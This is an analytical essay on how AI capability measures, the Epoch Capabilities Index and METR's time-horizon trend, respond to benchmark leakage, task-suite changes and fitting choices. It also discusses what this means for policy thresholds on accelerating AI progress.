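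## Indices that place models on one ability scale

SWE-bench Verified is also one of the benchmarks used in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a headline measure of AI progress, so the benchmark's faults can affect the index. The size of the effect depends on how the ECI combines results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method it uses.

### From scores to abilities

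The method gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. It is the inverse of the logit, so the equation is equivalent to logit(score) = α(C − D). A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope α of 1, a model scores 73% if its ability is one unit above the difficulty and 95% if it is three units above. The slope depends on how widely the benchmark's items vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them, so the curve is steep.

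Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs have scores, but overlapping results make it possible to compare two benchmarks even if no model was tested on both. For example, suppose all slopes are 1 and an old model scores 73% on test X and 27% on test Y. Y is then two units harder than X. If a newer model that was not tested on X scores 73% on Y and 50% on Z, then Z is one unit harder than Y and therefore three units harder than X. To get enough overlap, Ho and colleagues left out models with three or fewer benchmark results, and they report that changing this rule made little difference.

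A computer estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by searching for the values that minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values.

The scores alone do not fix the scale, because adding five units to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore give WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. This gives GPT-4 an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 an ability of 2.65. The ECI uses a rescaled version, in which Epoch AI lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130.00 with no confidence interval. This suggests that the model's score is held fixed to set the rescaled index.

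The ratio of two growth rates is the same whichever fixed points the analyst chooses. A safety rule can therefore refer to a doubling of the growth rate without defining what one point of ability means.

All scores are fitted together, so new results can change old estimates. Difficulty estimates are least certain for new benchmarks. When nearly all models score close to zero on a benchmark, their scores lie on the flat part of the curve, where many difficulty values fit about equally well. Ho and colleagues think their estimates for the hardest benchmarks are somewhat too high. When better models take such a benchmark, its estimated difficulty can fall, and so can the estimated abilities of models that nobody has retested. The estimated growth rate for 2024 may therefore differ between last year's fit and this year's. Comparisons between two periods should use estimates from the same fit.

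### When the mix effect disappears

Suppose a model of ability 1 takes two tests with slopes of 1 and difficulties of 0 and 2. It scores 73% and 27%, an average of 50%. The maintainers then replace the easier test with one of difficulty 3, on which the model scores 12%, and its average falls to 19%. Its estimated ability is still 1, because each score implies an ability of 1 once the test's difficulty is taken into account. An ability-scale index can therefore remain consistent through the kind of change that caused the large breaks in the Artificial Analysis index, if all its benchmarks measure the same ability and each keeps its difficulty.

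The first condition holds only roughly. If a model has an ability of 3 in coding and 1 in mathematics, an index with equal numbers of tests in the two subjects gives it about 2, while one with three coding tests for every mathematics test gives it about 2.5, so the mix effect returns. The number of separate abilities that benchmark results reflect is an empirical question. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its estimated ability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Adding coding tests would therefore favour Claude models. Even splitting one benchmark into two similar halves changes the index, because the halves together get twice the weight of the original.

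The second condition fails if a benchmark's difficulty drifts, for example because its items leak. Suppose the model of ability 1 has seen some items from the test of difficulty 0, and this raises its score by one logit, from 73% to 88%. The first test now implies an ability of 2, while the second still implies 1. Averaging the two gives an estimate of 1.5, half a unit too high.

Ho and colleagues minimise errors in scores rather than in logits, which gives an estimate of about 1.32 in this example. If the leak had instead raised the result on the harder test by one logit, from 27% to 50%, the same method would give about 1.75. The second leak has a larger effect because a one-logit gain adds 23 percentage points on the hard test but only 15 on the easy one. Leaks in hard benchmarks therefore distort the index more than leaks in nearly saturated ones.

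These figures assume that the difficulties are known. When they have to be estimated too, a leak can inflate the index by its full effect. Suppose an old model took only test A, and a newer model took both A and a new test B. If a leak of A raised the newer model's result on it by one logit, the newer model's estimated ability is one unit too high. No other model has taken B, so the fit can accommodate the error by overestimating B's difficulty by one unit. All the scores then match the predictions perfectly, and every later model that takes only B is also rated one unit too high.

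A steady leak may distort the trend less than a sudden one. If a model's ability rises by 0.5 units a year and a test also becomes 0.25 logits easier each year, its scores rise exactly as they would if the test had a slope of 1.5 instead of 1. The fit can absorb the drift into the slope and still get the ability trend about right, as long as the other benchmarks are sound. But a constant slope can't absorb a leak that begins suddenly or spreads faster than before. Part of that leak appears as faster growth in ability, which is the error that matters most to a rule about acceleration.

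### Leaving out one benchmark at a time

The ECI has no fixed weights to put into Kitagawa's formula. The simplest way to find out which benchmarks drive a rise is to refit the index with one benchmark left out at a time and record the rise after each refit.

As a small illustration, the table builds an index from the four coding tests on which Anthropic reported scores for both Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. It gives each test equal weight and a slope of 1, so the index's rise is the average gain in logits. This simplifies the real index, which estimates the slopes.

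| Benchmark left out | Rise from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.64 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.47 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 0.70 |
| DeepSWE | 0.70 |

Leaving out Verified makes the rise about a quarter smaller, while leaving out any other benchmark makes it slightly larger. These changes cancel out when added, so they show which benchmarks pull the rise up or down but don't divide it into shares. To get shares, an analyst can start with no benchmarks and average each one's contribution over the possible orders of adding them, though the rise with no benchmarks has to be set to zero by convention.

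Verified's large influence could come from its items being more alike in difficulty than those of the other tests, rather than from leakage. With a slope of 2.4, its gain of 1.13 logits would correspond to an ability gain of 0.47, the same as the average of the other three.

Leave-one-out analysis also misses problems that several benchmarks share. Removing one of five similar mathematics tests hardly changes the index, because the other four still reflect the same gain. Analysts should therefore leave out whole groups of related tests as well. If they remove the only benchmark that links old and new models, they can't use the index to compare those models.

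### Anchor tests and drift

Analysts can also measure the rise on a fixed set of anchor tests. They choose tests with private items and constant conditions, estimate each test's difficulty and slope from early models, and keep those values fixed. They then estimate the ability of later models from the anchors alone. If the full index rises faster than the anchored one, either the other benchmarks have become easier or they measure skills that the anchors don't.

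Anchors eventually saturate, which makes them less precise. An anchor with 500 equally difficult items and a slope of 1 measures ability to within about 0.18 units when a model scores 50%, but only to within about 0.41 when it scores 95%. Evaluators therefore have to introduce each new anchor while the old ones still distinguish the best models.

An analyst can test a single benchmark for drift by predicting each model's score on it from that model's other results and checking whether newer models increasingly beat the prediction. The comparison of AIME 2025 with MATH-500 was a test of this kind with only two benchmarks. Such a test can miss steady drift, which looks like a steep slope. A more sensitive test compares models of different ages but equal ability, such as a large old model and a small new one. If the newer models consistently do better on one benchmark, it has become easier for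 them, whether because of a leak, better agent software or more training in that subject.

Neither check works if all the benchmarks drift together. If every benchmark became half a logit easier for new models, the results would still agree with one another, and with slopes of 1 the index would rise by half a unit. Detecting this error requires outside evidence, such as results on fresh items.

The acceleration measured on these indices can depend heavily on which models and dates are compared. Ho and colleagues found that ability at the frontier grew by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95. Epoch AI later reported a similar ratio of 1.9 for the ECI (a 90% acceleration). But when Epoch AI compared reasoning models with other models, it found growth of 14 points a year against 6, a ratio of 2.3. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports a ratio of either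 1.86 or 4.28 on Anthropic's own version of the index, depending on which model marks the start of the faster period.

Comparing several measures makes conclusions somewhat less dependent on any one set of tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted different curves to four measures of AI progress and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models.

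### Anthropic's threshold and METR's estimate

As Cotra describes it, Anthropic's policy of July 2026 compares the current pace of overall progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to AI research. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects double that earlier pace, and the increase is plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs. These conditions specify no benchmark and no rule for changes in the tests, so whoever applies them has to choose the index and the baseline period, and decide what to do about leaked or replaced benchmarks.

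METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, to assess how fast Anthropic's models are improving. AECI adds many internal benchmarks to the public ones. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data. They estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They judged overall that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though a factor nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

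An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 leaves roughly even odds that the true ratio is above 2. This uncertainty makes a rule with a sharp limit hard to apply, as the dispute over Anthropic's August risk report shows. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low. METR used figures from that version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either measurement.

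AECI estimates the difficulty of each test, so it can adjust when one test replaces another, but it does not automatically correct for drift. In METR's comparison, the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, which gives some indication of the problem. Bot Mutiny describes two explanations that METR considers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the recent rise is a correction of the measurement, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. In the second case, the drift would be between companies instead of over time, because the same test would be easier for some developers' models than for others of equal ability.

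The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), instead attributes the industry's 2024 acceleration to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic's acceleration may be the effect of large-scale reasoning training, arriving a year later than at OpenAI. This could also help explain the ratio of 1.4, because a baseline that includes OpenAI's models already includes their faster pace. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's rate of progress did double, but the policy's second condition may not be met.

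By contrast, according to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and thinks factors other than AI assistance played a larger role in late 2025 than they do now. The late arrival of reasoning training could be one of those factors. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not end the disagreement either.

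The estimate also depends on which models are included. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart by model family. Anthropic's largest models used to belong to its Opus family and now belong to Mythos. A single jump when Mythos appeared, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits the data quite well. This matters for extrapolation because a new, larger model family might add ten points once without adding ten points every year. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could support the view that there was one jump and no lasting acceleration, but argues that the internal models rule it out.

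Small differences in the ratio lead to large differences in estimates of how much AI is helping researchers. Cotra estimates that for overall progress to be twice as fast, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, because the rest of the progress comes from growth in computing power. In her simple model, researchers' work speeds up by the square of that number, or about 6 to 9 times, though she uses 4 to 9 to allow for uncertainty. If overall progress were only 1.4 times as fast, the same calculation would give about 2.6 to 3.2 times.

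### Training loss as a fixed test

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December by Anthropic's chief science officer, presents the company's pretraining loss as a second way to track progress. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published his company's figures a month earlier and suggested that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measures. Under his proposal, no developer would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone.

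Measuring every model's loss on the same held-out text avoids a mix effect, because the test stays the same. OpenAI did this for 13 models, using a fixed set of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. This supports the view that progress has accelerated, without relying on benchmarks. But it concerns a different company from METR's estimate, and a sevenfold change on the loss scale can't be compared directly with a twofold change in AECI.

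Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but objects to it as the basis for a limit. One reason is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which among other things teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, lists these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
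| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss, yet its AECI score is 12 points below o3's. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. Across three versions of Claude Sonnet, it rose from 130 to 140 at almost the same loss. A limit on loss would have missed all of this progress. Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that such a limit would also give developers a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

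According to oaoage, Anthropic warns in its post that training design and evaluation format can also shift measured loss. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not their levels. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, argue that developers could game a limit on perplexity. For example, a model that never used the letter Z might be extremely capable but would predict ordinary text badly, so it would appear to be within the limit.

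According to oaoage's summary, Kaplan proposes instead to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, and to share data with OpenAI and others. This system still includes an ability index, so how the index handles changing tests still matters. Loss can serve as a check on the index. If both accelerate for the same company, leaked benchmarks alone are unlikely to explain it. If only the index accelerates, reinforcement learning and drift are both possible causes.

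### Whether to base a rule on the index

Anterola and colleagues propose applying such rules by measuring AI progress, establishing a baseline trend and checking whether a new model breaks it. They argue that such a threshold would cover the language in all three major companies' policies and that outsiders could audit it. An ability-scale index suits the task of measuring progress because no single benchmark remains informative from the start of the baseline period to the present. Such an index also reflects gains from reinforcement learning, and anyone can recalculate the public ECI, unlike an internal assessment.

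*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes a more fundamental objection, that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale, on which one unit always represents the same amount of improvement. Celsius is an interval scale because one degree always represents the same change in temperature. Without such a scale for AI capability, a claim that progress has doubled depends on the measure. For example, under Ho and colleagues' conversion from ability to time horizon, their trend of 0.55 units of ability a year corresponds to a time horizon that grows 7.6-fold each year. Ability rises by the same amount each year, but the gain in hours is 7.6 times the previous year's.

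The objection is strong against claims that AI has become "twice as capable". It is weaker against a rule that names its scale in advance, because such a rule tests only whether progress on that scale has sped up. But even on that scale, the same improvement might add more points as models get better, for example because the slopes of newer benchmarks are poorly estimated. The rule would then detect an acceleration that came from the scale rather than from the models.

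Ho and colleagues simulated AI progress to test how well their method detects accelerations. With moderate noise, it detected a sudden doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months if all models sped up. When there was no acceleration, it still raised a false alarm in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. If someone thinks there is a 25% chance that the rate of progress has doubled, an alarm should raise that chance to only about 47%, even if the method never misses a real doubling. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method with other evidence, to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

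That is a better use for the index than as the sole test of whether a company has crossed a threshold. Developers who choose the internal benchmarks can affect the result, even unintentionally, by adding tests on which their models improve unusually fast or slowly. A rule could require them to publish the rise with each benchmark left out in turn and the rise on a fixed set of anchor benchmarks, so outsiders can see whether the result depends on a few tests. An independent auditor could do the calculations for secret benchmarks.

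The rule should also specify how to treat uncertainty. On METR's figures, a rule that required action once the upper end of the interval passed 2 would already apply to Anthropic. A rule that used the central estimate of 1.9 would narrowly not apply, and one that used the lower end might not apply for a long time. The choice depends on whether a false alarm or a late one would do more harm, and the harm from each depends on whether the rule requires an investigation or requires a company to stop training.

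## How the choice of tasks moves the time-horizon trend

Time horizons are measured in hours rather than the arbitrary units of an ability scale, but they still depend on which tasks METR puts in its test suite. METR changed the suite twice in 2026. The first change, in January, shortened the estimated doubling time by a fifth, although the old and new estimates covered mostly the same models.

### From human times to a doubling time

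METR first gives every task a length. It pays skilled professionals to do the task as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task with one success in 1 hour and another in 4 hours has a length of 2 hours. Where METR has no usable times, an expert estimates the length. METR thinks its lengths probably overstate how long someone would take to do similar work in their own job, because its professionals start each task with little context.

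Each model then attempts each task, usually six to eight times, and METR fits a curve to that model's results:

probability of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the task's human time and σ is the same S-shaped function that the ECI uses. METR estimates the model's 50% time horizon, h, and the slope β, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and β is 0.6, the model succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks and 30% of eight-hour tasks, and it reaches 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less.

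Many tasks are variants of one another, and METR groups them into about 80 families. It divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. Finally, METR plots the horizons of leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

### A new suite and a faster trend

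METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes the January revision, which added 73 tasks, removed 15, altered 53 and left 102 unchanged, taking the suite from 170 tasks to 228. Many of the removals and alterations dealt with confusing descriptions, scoring errors and tasks that models could pass by cheating. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the others. METR also replaced Vivaria, its own software for running the tests, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

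METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days (confidence interval 129 to 211) to 131 days (107 to 161). This raised the estimated growth in time horizons from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year. Five more doublings would take 1.8 years at the new rate, compared with 2.3 years at the old one.

The new suite lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones:

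| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Between the first GPT-4 and GPT-5, the time horizon doubled 4.7 times on the old suite and 5.9 times on the new one. Half of the increase comes from a lower estimate for GPT-4 and half from a higher one for GPT-5, so an analyst who checked only the newest models would miss half of what made the trend steeper. The new software did not contribute to GPT-4's lower estimate, because METR ran the March 2023 version on the new tasks with the old software shortly before the model was withdrawn.

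The new doubling time of 131 days lies just inside the old interval, and the old one of 165 days lies just outside the new interval. METR points out that these intervals describe how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. Because the two suites share many tasks, their estimates should differ less than two independent ones, so the change can be meaningful even though the intervals overlap. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which would make the faster trend at least partly a mix effect.

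Since 2019, the time horizon has doubled every 196 days on average with either suite. This agreement is weaker evidence that the trend is stable across suites than it looks, because METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite. Both calculations use the same old estimates for these early models, and those estimates strongly influence a line fitted over six years.

Some readers took the revision as news about AI progress. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the new figures, gives the current pace in its headline as ten times a year and says this suggests a median of three years to artificial general intelligence. Tenfold yearly growth is a doubling time of 110 days. The old suite already gave 109 days for models released since 2024, and the new one gives 89. The starting year therefore affects the estimate even more than the suite does here.

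### Separating the tasks from the software

METR ran three models on both suites with both sets of software, giving all four combinations needed for a decomposition. The first four columns of figures are METR's, in minutes. The last two show each effect averaged over the two possible orders on a logarithmic scale.

| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | Both new | Effect of tasks | Effect of software |
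|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 | × 0.74 | × 0.74 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 | × 0.98 | × 1.04 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 | × 1.37 | × 0.92 |

For o3, switching to the new tasks multiplies the time horizon by 1.23 with the old software (94 to 116) and by 1.53 with the new software (78 to 119), for a geometric mean of 1.37. Switching to the new software multiplies the horizon by 0.83 on the old tasks and by 1.03 on the new ones, for a geometric mean of 0.92. Because the new software lowers the horizon on the old tasks but slightly raises it on the new ones, analysts should report both figures along with the average.

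The new tasks made the trend across the three models steeper. They lowered the weakest model's horizon by about a quarter, left the middle model's almost unchanged and raised the strongest model's by more than a third. From GPT-4o to o3, the measured horizon doubled 3.4 times with the old tasks and software and 4.6 times with the new ones. By this calculation, the tasks account for roughly three quarters of the difference and the software for the rest. METR rounded GPT-4o's results on the new tasks to whole minutes, so the software's share could be between about a sixth and a third.

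The task effect also combines several changes. Of the 53 altered tasks, 26 received a new human completion time, which can change a model's time horizon even if the model solves the same tasks as before. Isolating the effect of the new times would require refitting the new results with the old times.

These effects are small compared with the uncertainty in each horizon. o3's horizon, for example, is 119 minutes, with an interval from 73 to 201. But most of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and it cancels when the same model is run on the same tasks with different software. METR compared scores task by task on the old suite and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by about a third with the new software, from 122 minutes to 164, but its scores did not differ significantly.

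### The curve and the human times

In March 2026, Alexander Barry of METR examined how much the time horizons depend on the analysis, partly because METR had just corrected an error in its fitting procedure. The procedure had penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length, so removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less.

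The logistic curve causes a related problem even when there are no errors. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but even strong models occasionally fail one. Such failures are extremely improbable under a steep curve, so they make the fitted curve shallower. Barry took Claude Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although the altered results were strictly better, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours. METR (2026) had pointed out in a January note on the method's limitations that improvement on tasks a model solves only 20% of the time can also lower its 80% horizon, because two parameters can't fit the top and bottom of the curve separately.

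Barry's main results for recent models are these:

| Change in the analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Other reasonable curves | Falls by up to 35% | Rises by up to 100% |
| Correction for noise in human times | Falls by perhaps 30% (0 to 60%) | Rises by perhaps 20% (0 to 50%) |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | Falls by 10% to 15% | Changes less |
| Private tasks only | Usually changes by 5% to 10%, but falls by 40% for Opus 4.6 | Usually falls |

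Noise in human times matters most for the longest tasks in the suite. Barry estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. The tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore likely to be ones whose lengths METR overestimated, which is another case of regression to the mean. METR then credits the strongest models with solving longer tasks than they did.

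To estimate the size of this bias, Barry added more noise to the task lengths, measured how far the horizons moved, and extrapolated back to lengths with no noise. The range is so wide because this extrapolation goes beyond the available data. Capping the lengths at 8 hours is a cruder check, but it needs no extrapolation. Some models still had horizons above 8 hours after the cap, so extreme overestimates of a few long tasks can't be the only source of the high figures.

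### The public tasks

The suite's 34 public tasks, about 15% of the total, include all five from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems in machine learning. Leaving out the public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference comes from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one RE-Bench task, training a small chat model, at which Opus 4.5 had never succeeded. On another, the success rate rose from 25% to 100%.

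Either a leak or a real gain in one kind of work would produce this pattern. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks. Barry notes that RE-Bench consists of optimisation problems and that Opus 4.6 also did well on other tasks of that kind, and he suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter. His reading is plausible, though Anthropic's assurance about the tasks doesn't necessarily cover reworded material with the same content. The private-only figure can't distinguish a leak from a real gain, because removing the public tasks also removes all of RE-Bench and so changes the mix of tasks as well as the exposure. Testing on new private optimisation tasks would separate the two effects.

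Whatever the cause, 34 tasks are enough to change the short-term trend from a dramatic acceleration to none. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of about five hours and notes that Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months later. A rise from 5 hours to 12 in that time implies a doubling every two months, about twice as fast as the trend since 2023. If Opus 4.5's horizon on private tasks is also about five hours, as Barry's results for most models suggest, the rise to 7.2 hours on those tasks implies a doubling every five months, slightly slower than the trend.

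### The stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They let difficulty follow a flexible curve that never falls as tasks get longer, and used the same curve for every model. Difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the time humans take, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose.

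In the stretch of task lengths where difficulty rises slowly, a small gain in ability produces a large gain in time horizon. Suppose an improvement normally doubles a model's horizon. If difficulty rises only a quarter as fast with length, the same improvement doubles the horizon four times, for example from 2 minutes to 32. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Both versions of GPT-4 in the January revision have horizons in this stretch, where a task's length is a poor guide to whether a model will solve it.

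To compare their estimates with METR's, Nguyen and Fithian fitted each method to four fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. Their baseline was a version of METR's curve with one slope for all models, which Barry had found to predict unseen task families best. Their two methods beat it on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, all three methods gave nearly the same curve, so the flat stretch has little effect on current horizons.

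METR's overall chart changes surprisingly little. The new method also estimates each model's ability on a unitless scale. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled these estimates to minutes, the results matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's straight-line assumption seems to average out the flat stretch and recover something close to general ability on the suite. That makes the chart more useful as a record of progress, but it weakens the case for reading the vertical axis literally as minutes.

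Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth of the time horizon, since their estimates don't use release dates. They warn against assuming that difficulty keeps rising steadily beyond the longest tasks now available, which take about 30 hours. If week-long tasks were no harder than day-long ones, a modest gain in ability could extend the horizon from a day to a week. If difficulty instead rose steeply with length over that range, the horizon would grow more slowly even if ability improved as fast as before.

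### Errors that cancel and errors that tilt the line

METR treats each task's length as exactly known and uses only successful human attempts to estimate it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in those lengths through to the horizons and the trend, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some professionals fail. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

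The trend is more stable than the individual horizons because multiplying every human completion time by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. Only a proportional error that varies with task length can change the trend's slope.

ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have assigned stronger professionals to harder tasks, an error of this kind that the available data can't rule out. Suppose METR's four-minute tasks are timed correctly, but a typical professional would need eight hours for a task recorded as four. The two would then be 6.9 doublings apart instead of 5.9, and a doubling time of 131 days would shrink to about 112. Barry's noise correction would lengthen the doubling time instead. If tasks recorded as four hours really take two, the 131 days would become about 157.

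Over a long period, even a sizeable error in the time horizon at one end of the trend has a limited effect. The time horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is 7.5 doublings. Reducing only the Opus 4.6 figure by 30% removes half a doubling and lengthens the average doubling time by 7%. The same reduction would remove two fifths of the growth measured over the two and a half months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

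The reanalysis therefore supports the view that the trend is robust to errors in measuring how long tasks take people, but not that it is robust to the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task suite, the doubling time since 2023 changed by 21%, more than twice as much as in any of ErnestScribbler's variations.

### How much a few tasks can decide

Critics argue that the chart depends on a handful of tasks. In December 2025, *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that then mattered for the best models, so one or two more successes would raise the horizon significantly. Most were cybersecurity challenges or machine-learning projects. OpenAI had openly targeted both skills in its Codex coding models, and any developer could buy similar training tasks from data vendors. The post argues that developers have commercial reasons to train on exactly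 this kind of work, so the trend may not apply elsewhere, but it doesn't accuse them of training for the chart.

If 14 tasks are spread over two doublings of length, solving one more of them on every attempt raises a model's horizon by roughly 10%, which equals about 19 days of progress at the January rate. This estimate assumes that the slope of the curve is fixed and all tasks have equal weight, in which case the fitted curve has to predict as many solved tasks as the model solved. Moving the curve by one doubling changes the predicted number by about seven, so one more solved task moves it by about a seventh of a doubling.

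The number of different tasks, or even of task families, limits the precision of time-horizon estimates far more than the number of attempts at each task, because repeated attempts often have the same outcome. According to METR, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Across the whole dataset, Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, against about 60% if each attempt had been independent.

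The January suite reduced this problem for tasks of 8 to 30 hours, where it has about 16 tasks per doubling instead of seven. But it has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the data do little to limit how high the estimate of a strong model's horizon can go. Cotra reports an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which spans 3.6 doublings, or almost 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling.

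The critics are right about single models and short periods, so anyone who announces an acceleration from the latest two or three points should first check which tasks produced it. Their case is weaker against the long trend, because gaining 7.5 doublings required success on many tasks of very different lengths, and one or two successes due to luck or good training can't account for much of that gain.

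Their point about the types of task is harder to answer. If the long tasks are mostly cybersecurity and machine learning while the short ones are more varied, a model's horizon grows fastest when its developer concentrates on those two fields. The slope then reflects both the type and the length of the tasks, and correcting the human times doesn't separate the two. Barry, too, considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and notes that the types of task that happen to be common at a given length have a lot of influence. Fitting the trend separately for each type would help, but with so few long tasks, each fit would be very imprecise.

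### The November 2026 suite

By the summer, the January suite could no longer put an upper bound on estimates for the best models. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before. METR called the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, based partly on a small amount of evidence from Anthropic. The results would also be consistent with a faster advance, because Mythos 5 was close to the limit of what the tasks could measure.

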